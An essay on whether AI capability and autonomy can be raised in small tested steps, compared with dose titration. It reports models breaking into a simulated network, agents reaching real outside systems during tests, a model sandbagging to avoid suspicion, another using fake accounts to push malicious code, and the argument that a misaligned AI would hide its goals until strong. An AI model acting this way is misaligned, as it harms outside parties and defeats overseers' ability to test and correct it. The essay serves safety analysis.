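The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while the next two models did in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

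The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error weakens the result as evidence of what the model could do against a real company. It matters less for comparing the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed.

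A model can go from always failing at a task to always succeeding without a leap in its underlying skills. Suppose a break-in takes 30 steps, and failing any one of them ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time completes fewer than 1 in 100 break-ins. At 99% per step it completes 74 in 100, and at 99.9% it completes 97. Real models can retry a failed step, but the principle is the same. An evaluator who counts only complete break-ins will therefore see almost no successes for a long time, followed by a sudden rise.

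Tests of single skills show a gentler change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual challenges. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulating network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

Developers could therefore get more warning by scoring the parts of a dangerous task as well as the whole. They would still need to know which parts matter and how reliable each must be before the attack works. Even AISI, which knows a great deal about this, had expected the network to hold for much longer, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote.

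OpenAI was less surprised. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" level for hacking, but said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that preliminary tests could not rule that level out. This warning came from testing the new model before the public used it. Doctors have no equivalent, because they can only find out what a higher dose does to a patient by giving it. However, testing a model is only as safe as the test environment, and in 2026 several models escaped from theirs.

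### Whether harm appears before the next step

The wait before giving an AI system more capability or autonomy, like the wait between doses, has to be longer than the slowest process that leads to serious harm. In a narrow task such as renewing prescriptions, a patient may take the wrong tablets for months before bleeding. Requiring a minimum number of cases does not guarantee a long enough wait, because a busy service could process 1,000 renewals in a week or two. A regulator can fix this by also setting a minimum time.

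With general models, the steps seem to be getting bigger. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If studying a model properly takes six months, the logarithm used to fall by about 0.011 in that time and now falls by about 0.078, so the finished results describe a model much further behind the newest one than before.

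There are good reasons not to read too much into this burst. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the burst may end. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. He also reports that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

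Loss is also different from capability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate for Anthropic that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the rate would still halve the time available to learn from a step of a given size. It also makes little difference to safety testing whether a large step comes from a lasting acceleration or from a backlog.

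Some harms happen quickly but take a long time to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. By then AISI had tested two newer Claude models, so the feedback came too late to influence them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which is reassuring.

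A developer can also cross its own warning threshold without realising it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

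### Harm too slow for any wait

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a different kind of delay. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling or any single step looking dangerous.

The argument is that large institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need cooperative taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems take over this work, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. A company or country that keeps people in charge may lose out to one that does not. Economic power can then buy political influence, which can weaken the rules that might have slowed the process.

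If this is right, a pause of six months or even two years between models would not help much. Each step might bring benefits and reduce people's influence only slightly, and by the time people recognised the process, they would have less power to reverse it. Lithium can also damage the kidneys slowly while every blood level is in range, but doctors have a separate test for kidney function and can compare patients who take lithium with those who do not. Nobody could make a similar comparison for AI's effects on the world economy, because there is only one.

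The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how likely such an outcome is. Voters may notice falling wages or influence while they still have the power to respond, and governments could tax AI profits to support people who no longer earn much. Still, the argument is a reason to track measures that change slowly, such as workers' share of national income, as well as testing each new model.

### When a model can recognise a test

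A lithium level can mislead a doctor for many reasons, but a capable AI model, unlike lithium, might act differently because somebody is measuring it.

Højmark and colleagues collect several examples, some from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. In one example, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues also found in their own work that GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and wrote the code the way the user wanted. A score based on that answer would have suggested that the model was not reward-seeking.

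More tests do not necessarily help if a model can recognise them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden tendency to misbehave, and that such a model would misbehave in 5% of tests if it did not recognise them. After 100 tests without misbehaviour, the chance that the model has the tendency falls below 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 60% chance that a model with the tendency recognises every test of this type and behaves well. After the same 100 results, the chance that the model has the tendency is still about 6%, and it would remain about 6% after another 1,000 tests without misbehaviour.

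Narrow tasks are easier to check because physicians can review a random sample of real prescription renewals after the AI system has decided them, and the system has no way to tell which cases they will pick. Developers can similarly monitor real use of general models. But misuse and takeover attempts, the dangers that matter most, are rare in ordinary work, so developers rely on staged tests for them.

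Improved results are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The cause may be better training, which would be a reason to take the next step, or greater awareness of being evaluated, which would be a reason not to.

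Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

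This matters for any stepwise scheme. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, its safety gives little assurance that a stronger model will be safe. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

The INRatio meter also gave false reassurance, but doctors could compare it with a laboratory test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the published tests. Researchers have partial substitutes. For example, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a prompt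 as a test.

Outsiders also need to see the measurements. Hirsh and Poller discovered warfarin overdosing by comparing doses and bleeding rates between countries. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers advance faster. That concern is fair, but removing the evidence makes it harder for one company to learn from another's mistakes.

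### Whether a step can be undone

A patient who stops taking a drug usually clears it within days or weeks, although any damage may remain and stopping can also cause harm. An AI system's autonomy in a narrow task is even easier to withdraw.

Nobody can recall a general model once its weights are public. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in its internal evaluations in 2025. The safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models.

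A company that keeps its weights secret can therefore reverse its own step, but similar abilities may still become available through open models. If the gap between closed and open models stayed the same, an open model with the hacking ability of a closed model tested in November 2026 would be available for download between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability, so the delay could be longer.

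The short gap weakens the case for relying on rollback, but it still gives rollback some value, because a few months may be enough to repair the flaws that a dangerous model would exploit. The comparison with medicine suggests that developers should have much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before a release they can withdraw.

### Separate patients and identical copies

Doctors rely on patients being different. If each of 1,000 patients independently has a 1% chance of a serious reaction, about 10 will have one, and the chance of seeing none among the first 300 is about 5%. A doctor who starts with a few hundred patients will probably learn of the danger before treating the rest.

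Copies of one AI model share their faults. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that causes failure in some unusual situation, and 1,000 copies all meet that situation at once. The average number of failures is 10, the same as if each copy had a separate 1% chance of failing, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that they all fail together. Copies that have already worked without trouble, however many there are, give no warning of the flaw if none of them has met that situation.

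Even a narrow system has this weakness. If software that renews prescriptions has one wrong rule about how two drugs interact, it may make the same mistake for every patient who takes both. The narrow task limits the damage, because the software can only renew a prescription or refer the case.

Shared faults also help developers, who can study one copy closely, learn about all of them and repair them together, whereas a doctor has to titrate each patient separately. But copies do not behave identically each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or about 21%. A single run would probably have missed the problem, but at that rate the chance of missing it in 20 runs is below 1%. Repeated tests are therefore very good at finding common faults in situations that somebody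 has thought to test.

### The dispute over learning from small steps

People who favour small steps can cite an incident from July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another took part. The failure was serious, but people could still study and stop the models involved.

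Developers and lawmakers also responded to the warning. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the year's incidents, and some researchers and industry leaders came to favour slowing AI development soon. In September, METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). If developers had gone straight from harmless chatbots to far more capable agents, the first such failure might have been much worse.

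The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic reason to doubt that feedback from one step can guide the next in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system whose goals conflicted with its developers' goals would have good reason to cooperate while it was weak, because the developers would otherwise correct it or shut it down. It would act on its own goals only once it was strong enough to succeed. Until then, a safe system and a dangerous one would both behave well, so a longer record of good behaviour would not tell them apart.

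Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that some of the most dangerous problems would not arise in weaker systems, so developers could not practise on them. Similarly, monkeys tolerated the drug TGN1412 because their T cells did not respond to it as human T cells do. If the first failure at high capability kills everyone, developers also cannot use it to correct the next step.

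Much of the dispute depends on whether models will try to hide bad behaviour before they are good at hiding it. The evidence so far gives the optimists some support. Reward-seeking grew during o3's training and often appeared openly in the model's written reasoning. The Mythos model that made its own answer worse to avoid suspicion also wrote down why. Small steps make it more likely that developers will catch a model while its attempts at concealment are still this clumsy.

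How developers respond to bad behaviour matters as much as catching it. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only change what a model believes its graders reward in particular settings, without changing its underlying preferences. The model would then do better on the next tests but be just as dangerous. A doctor would make a similar mistake by giving a digoxin patient something for nausea and then taking the relief as proof that the dose was safe.

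The Hugging Face incident also cannot settle the question, because the agents involved did not conceal their intentions well enough to avoid detection. It is good evidence that small steps expose that kind of failure, but almost no evidence about a model that successfully conceals a dangerous goal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not show that such a model is likely, and the lack of visible misbehaviour is not evidence that one exists.

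*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes letting good performance widen an AI agent's permissions only up to a limit fixed in advance, which is one way to rely less on past behaviour.

The table sets out how far each condition for titration holds.

| Condition | Drugs | Autonomy in a narrow task | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one adjustable dose | Yes, for an unchanged product | Mostly, as long as the model stays the same | No, because pretraining loss leaves out later training |
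| The response is gradual and in one direction | Usually, though sometimes steep | Probably | Sometimes, but complete tasks can go from impossible to routine between two models |
| Harm appears before the next step | Often, but not with slow kidney damage | Yes, if the wait is long enough | Doubtful, and unlikely for slow harm to society |
| The measurement stays reliable | Mostly, and a second test can check it | Mostly, with random checks of real cases | Doubtful once a model can recognise tests |
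| The step can be undone | Usually, though some damage remains | Yes, apart from actions already taken | Only while the developer controls every copy |
| Failures are separate | Mostly, apart from faulty products and meters | No, but the task limits the damage | No, and many copies can fail together |
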